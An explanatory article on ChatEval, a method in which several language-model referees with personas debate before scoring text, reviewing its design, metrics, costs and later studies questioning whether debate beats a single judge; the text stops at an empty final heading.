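# ChatEval: judging text by debate among language-model referees

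## How language models came to judge text, and how judges are checked

ChatEval is a method for rating the quality of written text with a group of language models instead of human readers. Several copies of one model each take on a role, such as Critic or General Public, discuss the text, and give verdicts. A vote or an average then combines the verdicts into one result. Chan, Chen and colleagues released *ChatEval* as a preprint in August 2023 and presented a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their central claim is that models which discuss a text come closer to human opinion than one model judging alone. The claim grew out of an older problem, the lack of a cheap and reliable way to score open-ended text.

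### Why open-ended text is hard to score

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but there is no key for a summary, a chat reply or a page of advice. For a long time, the only trustworthy way to judge such text was to ask people, which is slow. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), better known as FairEval after its code, found that a person needs about three minutes to compare two chatbot answers to one question. At that rate, 80 questions take four hours and cost $30 per rater at roughly the US minimum wage. Evaluating the same questions cost $2 with GPT-4 and ten cents with ChatGPT.

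The older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference written by a human. BLEU, designed for translation, measures how many of the text's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE does something similar for summaries, and its variant ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share. These measures work tolerably when only a few outputs are correct, but they fail in conversation, where a good reply may share no words with the reference. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) reports that a "reply" made of the ten most common tokens in a dialogue corpus, repeated regardless of context, beat a trained dialogue model by 3.6 points on a word-overlap score. For dialogue, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 correlate with human ratings at only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. For news summaries, *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023)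 reports a correlation of 0.165 for ROUGE-L.

### One model as judge

By 2023, chat models followed instructions well enough that researchers could ask them to evaluate text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts, as a human rater would.

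The judge works in one of two formats. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and scores it. Comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under test. Grading scales better, though its scores may shift if the judge model changes. The FairEval prompt combines the two formats. The judge receives both answers and scores each from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score wins. The format affects how often the judge agrees with humans. When Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, it matched the human verdict 44.4% of the time when they asked for scores and 50.2% when they asked which answer was better.

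Another problem with grading is that models give whole numbers and tend to repeat the same one. On a scale of 1 to 5, most texts may get a 3, which hides real differences between them. G-Eval, the method of Liu and colleagues, reduces these ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The final score is the sum of p(s_i) × s_i, where p(s_i) is the probability of score s_i. A model that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 gives 3.4. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it 20 times and used the frequency of each score. More recently, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the technique to score model answers for safety.

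Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also padded 23 answers, each with a reworded copy of a list it already contained. The weaker judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. GPT-4 also sometimes accepted wrong solutions to simple maths problems that it could solve by itself.

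Such reservations did not slow the adoption of LLM judges. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. According to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), single judges are also common in public leaderboards and companies' internal tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 46 studies in its field in the first two months of 2026, compared with 7 in all of 2024.

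### Position bias and its correction

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues measured it by running every comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and counting the questions on which the verdict changed. The answers came from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 questions and ChatGPT on 66.

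GPT-4 favored the answer shown first, while ChatGPT favored the one shown second. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as judge, the figures were 2.5% and 82.5%. The prompt for both models included an instruction to ignore the order. Position mattered less when the answers clearly differed in quality. When Vicuna faced the weaker Alpaca-13B, swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on only 4 questions, although it still changed ChatGPT's on 42.

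The obvious remedy for position bias is to judge the two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie. Wang and colleagues instead scored each answer k times when it was shown first and k times when it was shown second, and the answer with the higher mean over all 2k scores won. They also changed the prompt to ask for the explanation before the scores, because a model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows a score cannot have informed it.

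With three samples in each order, GPT-4's agreement with the human label rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 58.7%. Most of that gain was possible without swapping the order. Six samples in one order, with the explanation first, reached 60.9% for GPT-4 and 55.6% for ChatGPT, so judging both orders added 1.6 and 3.1 points for the same number of samples. Chan and colleagues corrected for position in both their single judges and ChatEval, so the correction by itself should not favour either.

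Position effects have since shrunk. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the right option through all four places in an English multiple-choice exam. Accuracy varied by 15.3 points for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. But picking an exam option is a different task from comparing two essays, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found sensitivity to order in judges that handle images as well as text, with wide differences between models. The swap can also reduce accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered three models' accuracy by between 6.5 and 11.1 points on a set of adversarial examples.

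### The two test sets

To check a judge, researchers need texts that people have already rated. Chan and colleagues used two such sets.

The FairEval set has 80 open-ended questions from nine categories, including coding, common sense and writing. Each question comes with one answer from Vicuna-13B, one from ChatGPT, and a human label of win, tie or lose. Chan and colleagues credit the labels to a 2023 paper on role-playing judges by Ning Wu and colleagues. This seems to be a mistake, because Wang and colleagues describe how three of them labelled all 80 questions independently, with the answers in random order, and settled each label by majority. Chan and colleagues also report the same individual results for the three annotators as Wang and colleagues do.

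Wang and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority label, which that annotator's own vote had helped to decide. The three annotators scored 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0%, an average of 71.7%, and an equally skilled outsider would probably have scored lower. An LLM judge has no vote in the label either, so comparing its score directly with the 71.7% makes it look worse than it is. The annotators' scores also allow a rough estimate of how often they agreed with each other. Over 80 questions, the scores correspond to 55, 61 and 56 matches with the majority label, 172 in total. A unanimous question contributes three matches, a two-to-one split contributes two, and a question on which all three differ contributes one, whichever label it was given. If every question had split two to one, the total would be 160, so unanimous questions must outnumber three-way splits by 12. This means that two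 annotators agreed, on average, on between 43% and 58% of the questions.

Topical-Chat is a collection of conversations in which people talk about given facts. Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 dialogue contexts from it, gathered six replies to each, and recruited six dialogue researchers as raters, with three ratings for every one of the 360 replies. ChatEval uses four of the rated qualities:

| Name in ChatEval | Original question | Scale |
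|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Would a person naturally say this? | 1–3 |
| Coherence | Does it continue the conversation validly? | 1–3 |
| Engagingness | Is it interesting or dull? | 1–3 |
| Groundedness | How well does it use the given fact? | 0–1 |

The newer names come from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*.

The replies come from one model under four sampling settings and from two human sources: the original reply and a new one that the researchers collected. Chan and colleagues count these as six different systems, which overstates their variety. The two sets of human replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, while the model's averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. A judge can probably get a fair part of its correlation on this set just by distinguishing human replies from those of a weak 2020 model.

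### Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

On the FairEval set the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge gives the human label. One question is worth 1.25 percentage points. Accuracy is hard to read without knowing how much agreement luck would produce, and Cohen's kappa subtracts that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, p_e includes the share of questions to which the judge gives that label multiplied by the share to which the humans give it, and these products are summed over all labels. Suppose a judge matches the human label on 60% of questions and would match it on 40.3% by chance. Then κ = (0.600 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) = 0.197 / 0.597 = 0.33. The 2023 preprint reports these values, 60.0% and 0.33, for ChatEval with ChatGPT.

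A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A judge that gave the same verdict on every question would have a kappa of exactly 0, however high its accuracy. Llama2-Chat-7B, a small open model that Chan and colleagues tried as a single judge, came close to this. Its accuracy was 37.5%, above the one in three expected from guessing blindly among three labels, but its kappa was −0.01.

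Kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits win, tie and lose but not ratings on a scale, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. For Topical-Chat, researchers therefore check whether the judge puts the replies in the same order as people do. Spearman's ρ converts each side's scores to ranks and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them. Kendall's τ, in its simplest version, is the number of pairs of replies that both sides put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. If people rank four replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the two sides agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one. That gives a τ of 4/6, or 0.67, but a ρ of 0.80, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

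Tied scores can also distort correlations. Liu and colleagues removed the probability weighting from G-Eval with GPT-4, so that it gave whole-number scores. On news summaries, its Spearman correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.502, but its Kendall correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They attributed the rise to ties and warned against reading it as better judgment.

Liu and colleagues mislabelled their results for Topical-Chat. The caption lists Spearman and Kendall correlations, but the columns hold Pearson and Spearman, as their own text and the matching figures in Zhong and colleagues confirm. Chan and colleagues reprint the Pearson values for G-Eval, ROUGE-L, BLEU-4 and BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) under the heading of Kendall, so only the Spearman figures allow a comparison between ChatEval and those methods.

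### From one judge to several

Researchers who use human raters rarely rely on just one, because a single rater has personal biases and judges less well on some days. Chan and colleagues followed this practice and questioned whether automatic evaluation should depend on a single verdict. They also had a precedent in two papers from May 2023, in which language models improved their answers by arguing.

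Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave the same problem to three copies of ChatGPT. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own, for two rounds. On arithmetic, one copy alone was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work 69.0%, and this debate 81.8%. On grade-school maths problems, debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

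In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one debater argue the affirmative side and told another to disagree, while a third model decided when they had reached a solution. On 200 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, compared with 29.5% for a majority vote over repeated attempts. GPT-4 without debate scored 51.0%. Human raters also preferred the translations produced by debate.

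ChatEval uses debate to judge answers rather than solve problems, and the case for debate is less obvious there. If one copy of a model points out an arithmetic error, the others can redo the sum. Two referees who disagree about which of two pages of advice on stress is more helpful have nothing comparable to check. Du and colleagues also noticed that their models were fairly agreeable, perhaps because of training on human feedback, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Referees who agree after a debate may have persuaded one another, or one may have given in without being persuaded.

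## How a ChatEval debate runs, and what each part contributes

In ChatEval's default setting, two referees take turns speaking, twice each. Every referee gives its own verdict in the last turn, and ChatEval does not require them to agree.

### The prompt and the verdict

Chan and colleagues give every referee the same prompt template, filled in with the question, the two answers (labelled Assistant 1 and Assistant 2), the discussion so far and the referee's persona. Referees judge helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and give each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The template includes instructions to discuss the answers with the other referees before judging and to keep each remark short. The single judge in their comparisons gets the same template without the earlier discussion and the persona.

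In the last turn, the referee gets one more instruction, which appears in the README that Chan and colleagues published with their code. The referee must write an explanation before the two scores, as in FairEval, and need not give the same scores as the others. All referees in a debate run on the same model, with the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, set to 0. ChatEval averages the referees' scores, or takes a majority vote if they name a winner instead.

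The choice between these rules can change the result. In the README's sample output, two referees compare answers about what influences consumer behaviour. General Public gives the first answer 8 and the second 9, while Critic gives both 8. The second answer wins on average, 8.5 to 8, but in a vote one referee would have chosen the second answer and the other a tie. The sample also gives little evidence that discussion helps, since Critic's explanation opens with the same sentence as General Public's and rewords much of the rest.

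### Five personas, three of them from news

Three of the five personas come from *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which had a language model compare news summaries from the viewpoints of different readers. General Public follows the story, Critic checks the writing, and News Author checks the summary against the original article. Chan and colleagues adapted these three and added Psychologist and Scientist.

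The role descriptions keep much of their old wording, which fits question answering badly. General Public is still "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation", even when the question is about stress or Python. Critic still checks "summary writing", and News Author still looks for consistency with an original article that does not exist.

ChatEval adds instructions to the personas on how the referees should treat each other. Critic must question the others' judgments and offer an alternative when two answers seem equally good. News Author, Psychologist and Scientist must help the others decide, and General Public must think independently. The readers in the earlier work needed no such instructions because they never talked to each other, and a single prompt collected all their votes.

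Wu and colleagues also had the model invent four extra readers to suit each article. Without them, the average correlation with human ratings on three sets of summaries fell from 0.761 to 0.705. ChatEval has no tailored readers, though Chan and colleagues mention the idea as a possible improvement.

### Who hears what

The communication strategy determines which earlier messages each referee sees before speaking. In the one-by-one strategy, the referees speak in a set order, and each reads what the others have already said. With two referees who each speak twice, A goes first, B replies, A responds to B, and B speaks last.

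In simultaneous-talk, all referees write their messages for a turn before seeing each other's. The messages then go into a shared buffer and from there into every referee's history. Speaking order no longer matters, but referees can't reply to each other until the next turn. Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer adds another model that summarizes the discussion at the end of each turn. The referees read this summary instead of the full messages.

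The pseudocode in the appendix differs from this description in several places. Algorithm 1, which covers one-by-one debate, adds each message to the histories of the speaker and the referees later in the order, but it never adds anything to the first referee's history. With two referees, A would speak twice without seeing any of B's messages, so only B could respond to the other referee.

This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, not in the program. The README does not describe how messages pass between referees, but in the paper's own example the first speaker thanks the other two for their points. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also provide indirect evidence in *Belief in Authority*, where they ran ChatEval's code with two referees and changed only the role names. General Public always spoke first, and its verdict moved towards the other referee's once that referee had spoken. With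 the model DeepSeek R1 and a second referee named Expert, General Public's opening verdict matched Expert's first verdict on 82.5% of the FairEval questions. By the fourth message, the match had risen to 92.5%.

The descriptions of the summarizer also conflict. In the text of the ICLR version, the summary replaces each referee's history, but in Algorithm 3 it is added to the existing history, as in the text of the 2023 preprint. Replacing the history keeps the prompt short however long the debate lasts, while appending adds one summary to it per turn. Algorithm 2, for simultaneous-talk, never empties its buffer, so from the third turn on the referees would read the oldest messages more than once. This would not affect the usual two-turn debates.

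### An example: dealing with stress

The preprint by Chan and colleagues includes a debate about two answers to the question "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" The first answer has seven tips and the second has eight. Most of the tips overlap: exercise, sleep, diet, time management and professional help. Three referees, Alice, Bob and Carol, each speak twice.

Alice prefers the second answer because it is slightly more detailed and mentions techniques such as muscle relaxation and aromatherapy. Bob agrees with her, but points out that the first answer is more concise and asks whether the extra detail helps. Carol finds both answers equally valuable. She begins with their "consistency with the question", which looks like News Author's duty to the original article, adapted to a task that has no article.

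In the second turn, Alice acknowledges the other two but keeps her preference. Bob now argues that the better answer depends on the reader, since someone who feels overwhelmed may want short advice, and says it is hard to rank one above the other. Carol agrees with Bob. ChatEval's result is a tie, which matches the human label.

Chan and colleagues describe the ending as a consensus reached through compromise, but Alice never gives up her preference in the messages they print. A tie wins by two votes to one. If the referees had given scores instead, and Alice had put the second answer one point ahead while the others scored the two answers equally, the second answer would have won on average. Bob is the only referee who changes position, and he moves toward the verdict that Critic's instructions favour when two answers are close. There is no single judge's verdict on this question for comparison,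 so the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that discussion produced the right label.

### Calls, money and time

Two referees with two turns each need four calls to the model. To correct for position bias, the whole debate has to run again with the answers swapped, which makes eight calls per question, compared with two for a single judge. Over the whole FairEval set, the debate takes 640 calls and a single judge takes 160. A third referee would raise the count to twelve per question. *ADL 2023 final project*, a later program on Ecosyste.ms that is based on ChatEval's code, has a separate script for the swapped run.

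Chan and colleagues report these costs for the set. In an ensemble, several personas judge independently and the program averages their scores.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | $2.90, 10 min | $0.11, 3 min |
| Ensemble | $8.70, 10 min | $0.33, 3 min |
| Debate | $12.30, 36 min | $0.41, 11 min |

ChatEval estimates the cost of human labelling at $90, so even the GPT-4 debate costs only about a seventh as much. The debate costs 4.2 times as much as a single GPT-4 judge, which is close to what we would expect from the number of calls. The ensemble takes no longer than one judge because its members can work at the same time, while referees in a one-by-one debate have to wait for each other.

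With both models, the ensemble costs exactly three times as much as a single judge, which suggests that it combined three verdicts, although the default debate has two referees. The costs also seem to be calculated rather than billed, since G-Eval with GPT-4, which samples each score 20 times, is listed at $58, exactly 20 times the price of the single judge.

### Testing the parts one at a time

Chan and colleagues tested the parts of ChatEval with ChatGPT on the FairEval set. To see whether personas matter, they gave both referees the same description, which called them only "Annotator". Accuracy was 53.8%, the same as for a single judge, and kappa was 0.25, slightly below the single judge's 0.27. With different personas, accuracy was 60% and kappa was 0.33. They concluded that diverse roles are essential to the method.

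The result is plausible, because two copies of a model with the same description have little to disagree about at temperature 0. But the gap between 53.8% and 60% is only five questions out of 80 (43 versus 48). Even if those five were the only questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If the versions differed on more questions, the evidence would be weaker.

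It is also unclear which change explains the test's result, because the Annotator description removes both the variety of viewpoints and the personas' instructions about how to argue, such as Critic's instruction to question the others. Those instructions could matter by themselves, as Du and colleagues' work with stubborn debaters suggests. A version with two identical Critics would have helped to separate the two explanations.

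A referee's name alone can also affect how often referees agree. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two referees called General Public and changed only the second one's role name. When both were General Public, GPT-4o's opening verdicts for the two roles agreed on 91.3% of the FairEval questions. When the second was called Judge, they agreed on 53.8%. DeepSeek R1's agreement fell from 93.8% to between 80.0% and 87.5%, depending on the title. Choi and colleagues infer that an authoritative title makes a referee hold on to its own view, while a referee called General Public gives way easily. They measured agreement between referees, not agreement with human labels, so their results don't show which names make the verdicts more accurate.

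Chan and colleagues then built groups of specialists for four of the question categories. The coding group, for instance, included a referee told that it was Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. The coding, writing and knowledge groups each did at least as well as the other groups on questions in their own field. But each category had only about nine questions on average, so one verdict can change a group's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

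In the preprint, accuracy rose with more referees to a peak of 62.5% with three and four, then fell with five. The preprint also gives a slightly inconsistent figure of 60% for three referees with the same strategy and number of turns. The ICLR version reports that accuracy rose with the number of referees under all three strategies. Each new referee also adds a persona and a verdict to average, and both could improve accuracy without any discussion.

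In tests of one to five turns, longer debates brought no clear gain under one-by-one or simultaneous-talk. Chan and colleagues suspect that the growing history weakens the model's reasoning. The summarizer strategy supports this, since it is meant to keep the history short and it improved steadily with more turns as well as more referees. Another possible reason is that the referees settle early. In the free debates that Choi and colleagues ran, most of General Public's movement came in the first four messages, and the next eight changed little.

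The two versions of the paper differ on which strategy is best. In the preprint, with three referees and two turns, one-by-one scored 60% and the other two strategies 55% each, a difference of four questions out of 80. The ICLR version covers more combinations of referees and turns, and in it all three strategies peaked between 60.0% and 62.5%, a range of two questions. Each peak is the best of several settings on the same 80 questions, so it probably overstates how well that setting would do on new ones. These results give little reason to prefer one strategy over the others.

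### When roles make the judgment worse

A larger experiment from August 2026 casts doubt on the value of personas. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries from the SummEval collection. In the main version, one referee was strict and the other lenient. Each scored the text independently, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two referees' scores. Another version used two neutral referees.

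The main measure was root-mean-square error (RMSE), for which lower is better. It gives the typical distance from the human score on a scale of 1 to 5, with large misses counting more heavily. The table also gives Spearman's ρ, for which higher is better. All figures are averages over the six models.

| Method | Essays: RMSE | Essays: ρ | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
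| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Debate, both neutral | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |

Song and colleagues found, as ChatEval did, that debate between referees with identical roles was no better on average than a single judge. But different roles, which raised accuracy in ChatEval, made the scores worse in their study. They attribute this to the strict referee. People gave the essays 3.49 on average. The midpoint between a strict and a lenient judge working alone was about 3.15, but the debate ended at 2.90, so the lenient referee shifted its score more than the strict one did. Hiding each referee's numerical scores from the other increased the error further, which is evidence against the referees merely anchoring on each other's numbers.

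Song and colleagues point out that their experiment is not a replication of ChatEval. Their roles push scores up or down, while ChatEval's personas differ in what they look for. Their referees also score one text at a time, whereas ChatEval's referees compare two answers on the FairEval set. A referee who is equally harsh on both answers does not change the winner, so much of the RMSE result would not carry over.

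The rank correlations are a better guide for ChatEval, because a uniform shift in scores does not affect them. They also fell when the strict and lenient referees debated. Making both referees neutral recovered most of the loss on the summaries but only about a third of it on the essays, so something in the exchange itself seems to have hurt the ranking of the essays. But Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest open models in the test, came closer to the human scores in a neutral debate than alone, on both the essays and the summaries.

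## Whether debate beats a single judge or a simple vote

A debate collects several verdicts and also lets the referees read each other's arguments, so comparing it with a single judge doesn't show whether the discussion helped. The 2023 preprint compared debate only with a single judge. For the ICLR version, Chan and colleagues added a comparison with an ensemble, in which the personas judge without reading each other's arguments.

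### Results on the FairEval set

| Method | ChatGPT accuracy (%) | ChatGPT kappa | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.7 ± 1.4 | 0.27 | 60.8 ± 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble | 55.5 ± 0.7 | 0.29 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Debate | 60.0 ± 0.9 | 0.30 | 63.8 ± 0.9 | 0.40 |

These are averages over five runs, and the ± gives the standard deviation between runs. Debate scored highest with both models, and the ensemble improved on the single judge by only about a quarter as much as debate did. Chan and colleagues conclude that the exchange in natural language is crucial. Debate also beat FairEval's best results, but only by about one question out of 80 with each model.

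ChatGPT's debate is 4.5 points more accurate than its ensemble, but its kappa is only slightly higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.29. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 37% for the ensemble and 43% for the debate. The debate's verdicts must therefore have favoured the labels that human raters gave most often, more than the ensemble's did, and most of the extra accuracy is no more than that shift would produce by chance. The two measures conflict less for GPT-4, where chance agreement is about 38% for the ensemble and 40% for the debate.

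In the preprint, Chan and colleagues report that debate raised the number of questions judged correctly from 43 with a single judge to 48 for ChatGPT, and from 49 to 51 for GPT-4.

The ± in the ICLR table is little help in deciding how far to trust such gains, because it only measures how much a score varies when the same model judges the same 80 questions again. A different set of 80 questions would also have given a different score. For an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from having only 80 questions is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 80), or about 5.5 percentage points, compared with the reported spread of 0.9 for debate.

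The 5.5 points probably overstates the uncertainty in the difference between two judges, because both face the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test, such as McNemar's, would account for this by using only the questions that one judge got right and the other got wrong, but the published totals don't show how many of those there were. With GPT-4, the best case for debate is that the judges differed on exactly two questions and debate won both, but one judge or the other would win both by chance half the time. With ChatGPT, the best case is that debate won all five questions on which the judges differed, and a split that uneven has a 6% probability by chance, as in the persona test. If the judges instead differed on 15 questions and debate won ten, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

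Debate's lead over the ensemble is even smaller, at 3.6 questions with ChatGPT and 1.8 with GPT-4. The three methods ranked in the same order with both models, which is slight evidence for debate, although both models judged the same 80 questions.

### Topical-Chat and the 16% gain

Chan and colleagues report their largest improvement on Topical-Chat, where debate among GPT-4 referees reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.684 with the human ratings, 16.3% above the 0.588 of G-Eval with GPT-4. But G-Eval also differs in its prompt and scoring method. A single GPT-4 judge with ChatEval's prompt already reached 0.658, and the ensemble reached 0.664. Debate improved on that single judge by 0.026, or about 4%.

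The larger figure is more widely repeated. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of the field, gives ChatEval's gain in correlation as "roughly 10-16% over single-agent prompting". This range seems to come from the two comparisons with G-Eval. The wording is defensible because G-Eval prompts a single model, but most readers would take the range as the effect of debate. The 10% is also unsound because it is based on the mislabelled Kendall figures for G-Eval.

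The average also hides large differences between the four qualities:

| Spearman's ρ | GPT-4, single | GPT-4, debate | ChatGPT, single | ChatGPT, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.532 | 0.630 | 0.474 | 0.441 |
| Coherence | 0.591 | 0.619 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| Engagingness | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Groundedness | 0.774 | 0.722 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.684 | 0.544 | 0.552 |

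Nearly all of GPT-4's gain from debate comes from judging naturalness. Debate raised its average across the other three qualities by only 0.002 and made it worse at judging groundedness. Debate made ChatGPT worse at judging naturalness but better at judging groundedness. Only engagingness improved with both models, although the same qualities should improve with both if debate helped with some particular kind of judgment. ChatGPT's average with debate was also below the 0.585 that G-Eval reached with GPT-3.5.

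### A retest without human labels

The most direct retest of ChatEval is *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025). It measured how consistent judges were, without human labels, on 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The main measure, here called order inconsistency, is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changed when the answers were swapped. A second measure counts how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to give a coherent ranking. This detects circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

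More consistent judges also seem to be more accurate. Across 13 models, order inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on one labelled benchmark and 0.89 on another. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both consistency measures.

Feng and colleagues ran ChatEval with three referees (Critic, Psychologist and Scientist) who spoke one by one for two rounds. On the hard version of the test, where all six answers come from the same model, order inconsistency (lower is better) was as follows.

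| Judge | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, verdict only | 0.386 | 0.649 |
| Single judge, with explanation | 0.388 | 0.413 |
| ChatEval | 0.651 | 0.518 |

Feng and colleagues compared ChatEval with the judge that gave only a verdict. Against that baseline, debate made the smaller model much worse and the larger one better. But referees in a debate write out their reasons, so a single judge that also explains its verdict is a fairer baseline. The larger model scored 0.413 as a single judge explaining its verdict and 0.518 with ChatEval, where lower is better. Its apparent gain from debate therefore probably came from writing down reasons, which a single judge can also do. On the easy version, where the answers come from models of very different strength, ChatEval was less consistent than either baseline with both models.

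Feng and colleagues also tried a single round of debate, the simultaneous-talk format, and a General Public referee in place of the Psychologist. Every variant did worse than the baseline without debate.

The test is somewhat harsh on ChatEval because it judges the verdict from each order separately, while ChatEval normally combines the two, which cancels a simple preference for first or second place. Still, if the two verdicts conflict on most pairs, combining them leaves little to base a decision on. People are not very consistent on this test either. When Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different graduate students, the order inconsistency on hard pairs was 0.332.

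Having the judge first write a list of criteria for each question and then apply it to every pair of answers took less compute and helped more, reducing order inconsistency by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues suggest that judges otherwise shift their standards from one pair to the next.

### How a confident mistake spreads

One debate that Feng and colleagues print is about tektites, glassy stones that form when a meteorite melts the ground. The first answer correctly links some of them to the Chicxulub impact 66 million years ago. Alice, who speaks first, says that there is no scientific evidence for this and that the answer must be rejected. She also says that a date of 0.8 million years for another group of tektites is incorrect, then gives the right range as 0.75 to 0.8 million years.

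Bob, the Psychologist, accepts the supposed errors and adds that the second answer is easier to follow. Carol agrees with both and asks only for more detail about how the stones form. In the second round, Alice says she agrees with "Alice, Bob, and Carol", and all three repeat their positions and unanimously choose the worse answer.

Feng and colleagues blame Alice's authoritative tone and the influence of the first opinion. That fits the transcript, but all three referees run on the same model, so Bob and Carol may have held the same false belief before Alice spoke. Collecting each referee's verdict separately before the debate would have shown which explanation was right. Either way, giving the referees different personas added no knowledge of geology.

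Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, recorded the verdict before the debate. They took pairs of answers, changed a detail that should not affect the verdict, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. In one test they swapped the order of the answers, in another they padded one answer, in a third they told the judge that most people preferred one of the two, and in a fourth they asked the judge to reason through the task first.

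When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself, its consistency under a change of order fell from 0.793 to 0.667 after the first exchange, and two more rounds did not restore it. The other three measures also fell. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with every combination of models they tried, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 0.821 to 0.715 on the first measure.

Ma and colleagues describe this as amplified bias. A simpler reading is that the verdicts became noisier, since a judge that changes its verdicts at random scores worse on all four tests even if it isn't biased.

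Their set-up also differs from ChatEval in ways that could make it less stable. It has only two roles, General Public and Critic. General Public judges first, Critic responds, and General Public may then revise its verdict. Only General Public's final verdict counts, whereas ChatEval combines the verdicts of all referees. Ma and colleagues also go further than ChatEval by encouraging Critic to reach a different verdict from General Public's, which will sometimes lead Critic to talk General Public out of a correct one.

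DEBATE, a framework that Kim and colleagues published in 2024, also includes an agent whose job is to attack the evaluation, according to *When AIs Judge AIs*. Whether such a critic helps probably depends on how good its own judgment is. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini a critic that they had modified internally so that the order of the answers could not affect it. GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 0.793 alone to 0.817 after one round with the critic and 0.831 after three. The critic was also a different model, which may explain part of the gain.

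How referees use each other's opinions also seems to matter. In another arrangement, several models judged independently, and then one model read all their verdicts and wrote a final one. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the final verdict after reading those of four models, consistency under a change of order was 0.819 on the same data. So reading other opinions did not make the verdict less stable in this case.

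### Voting without discussion

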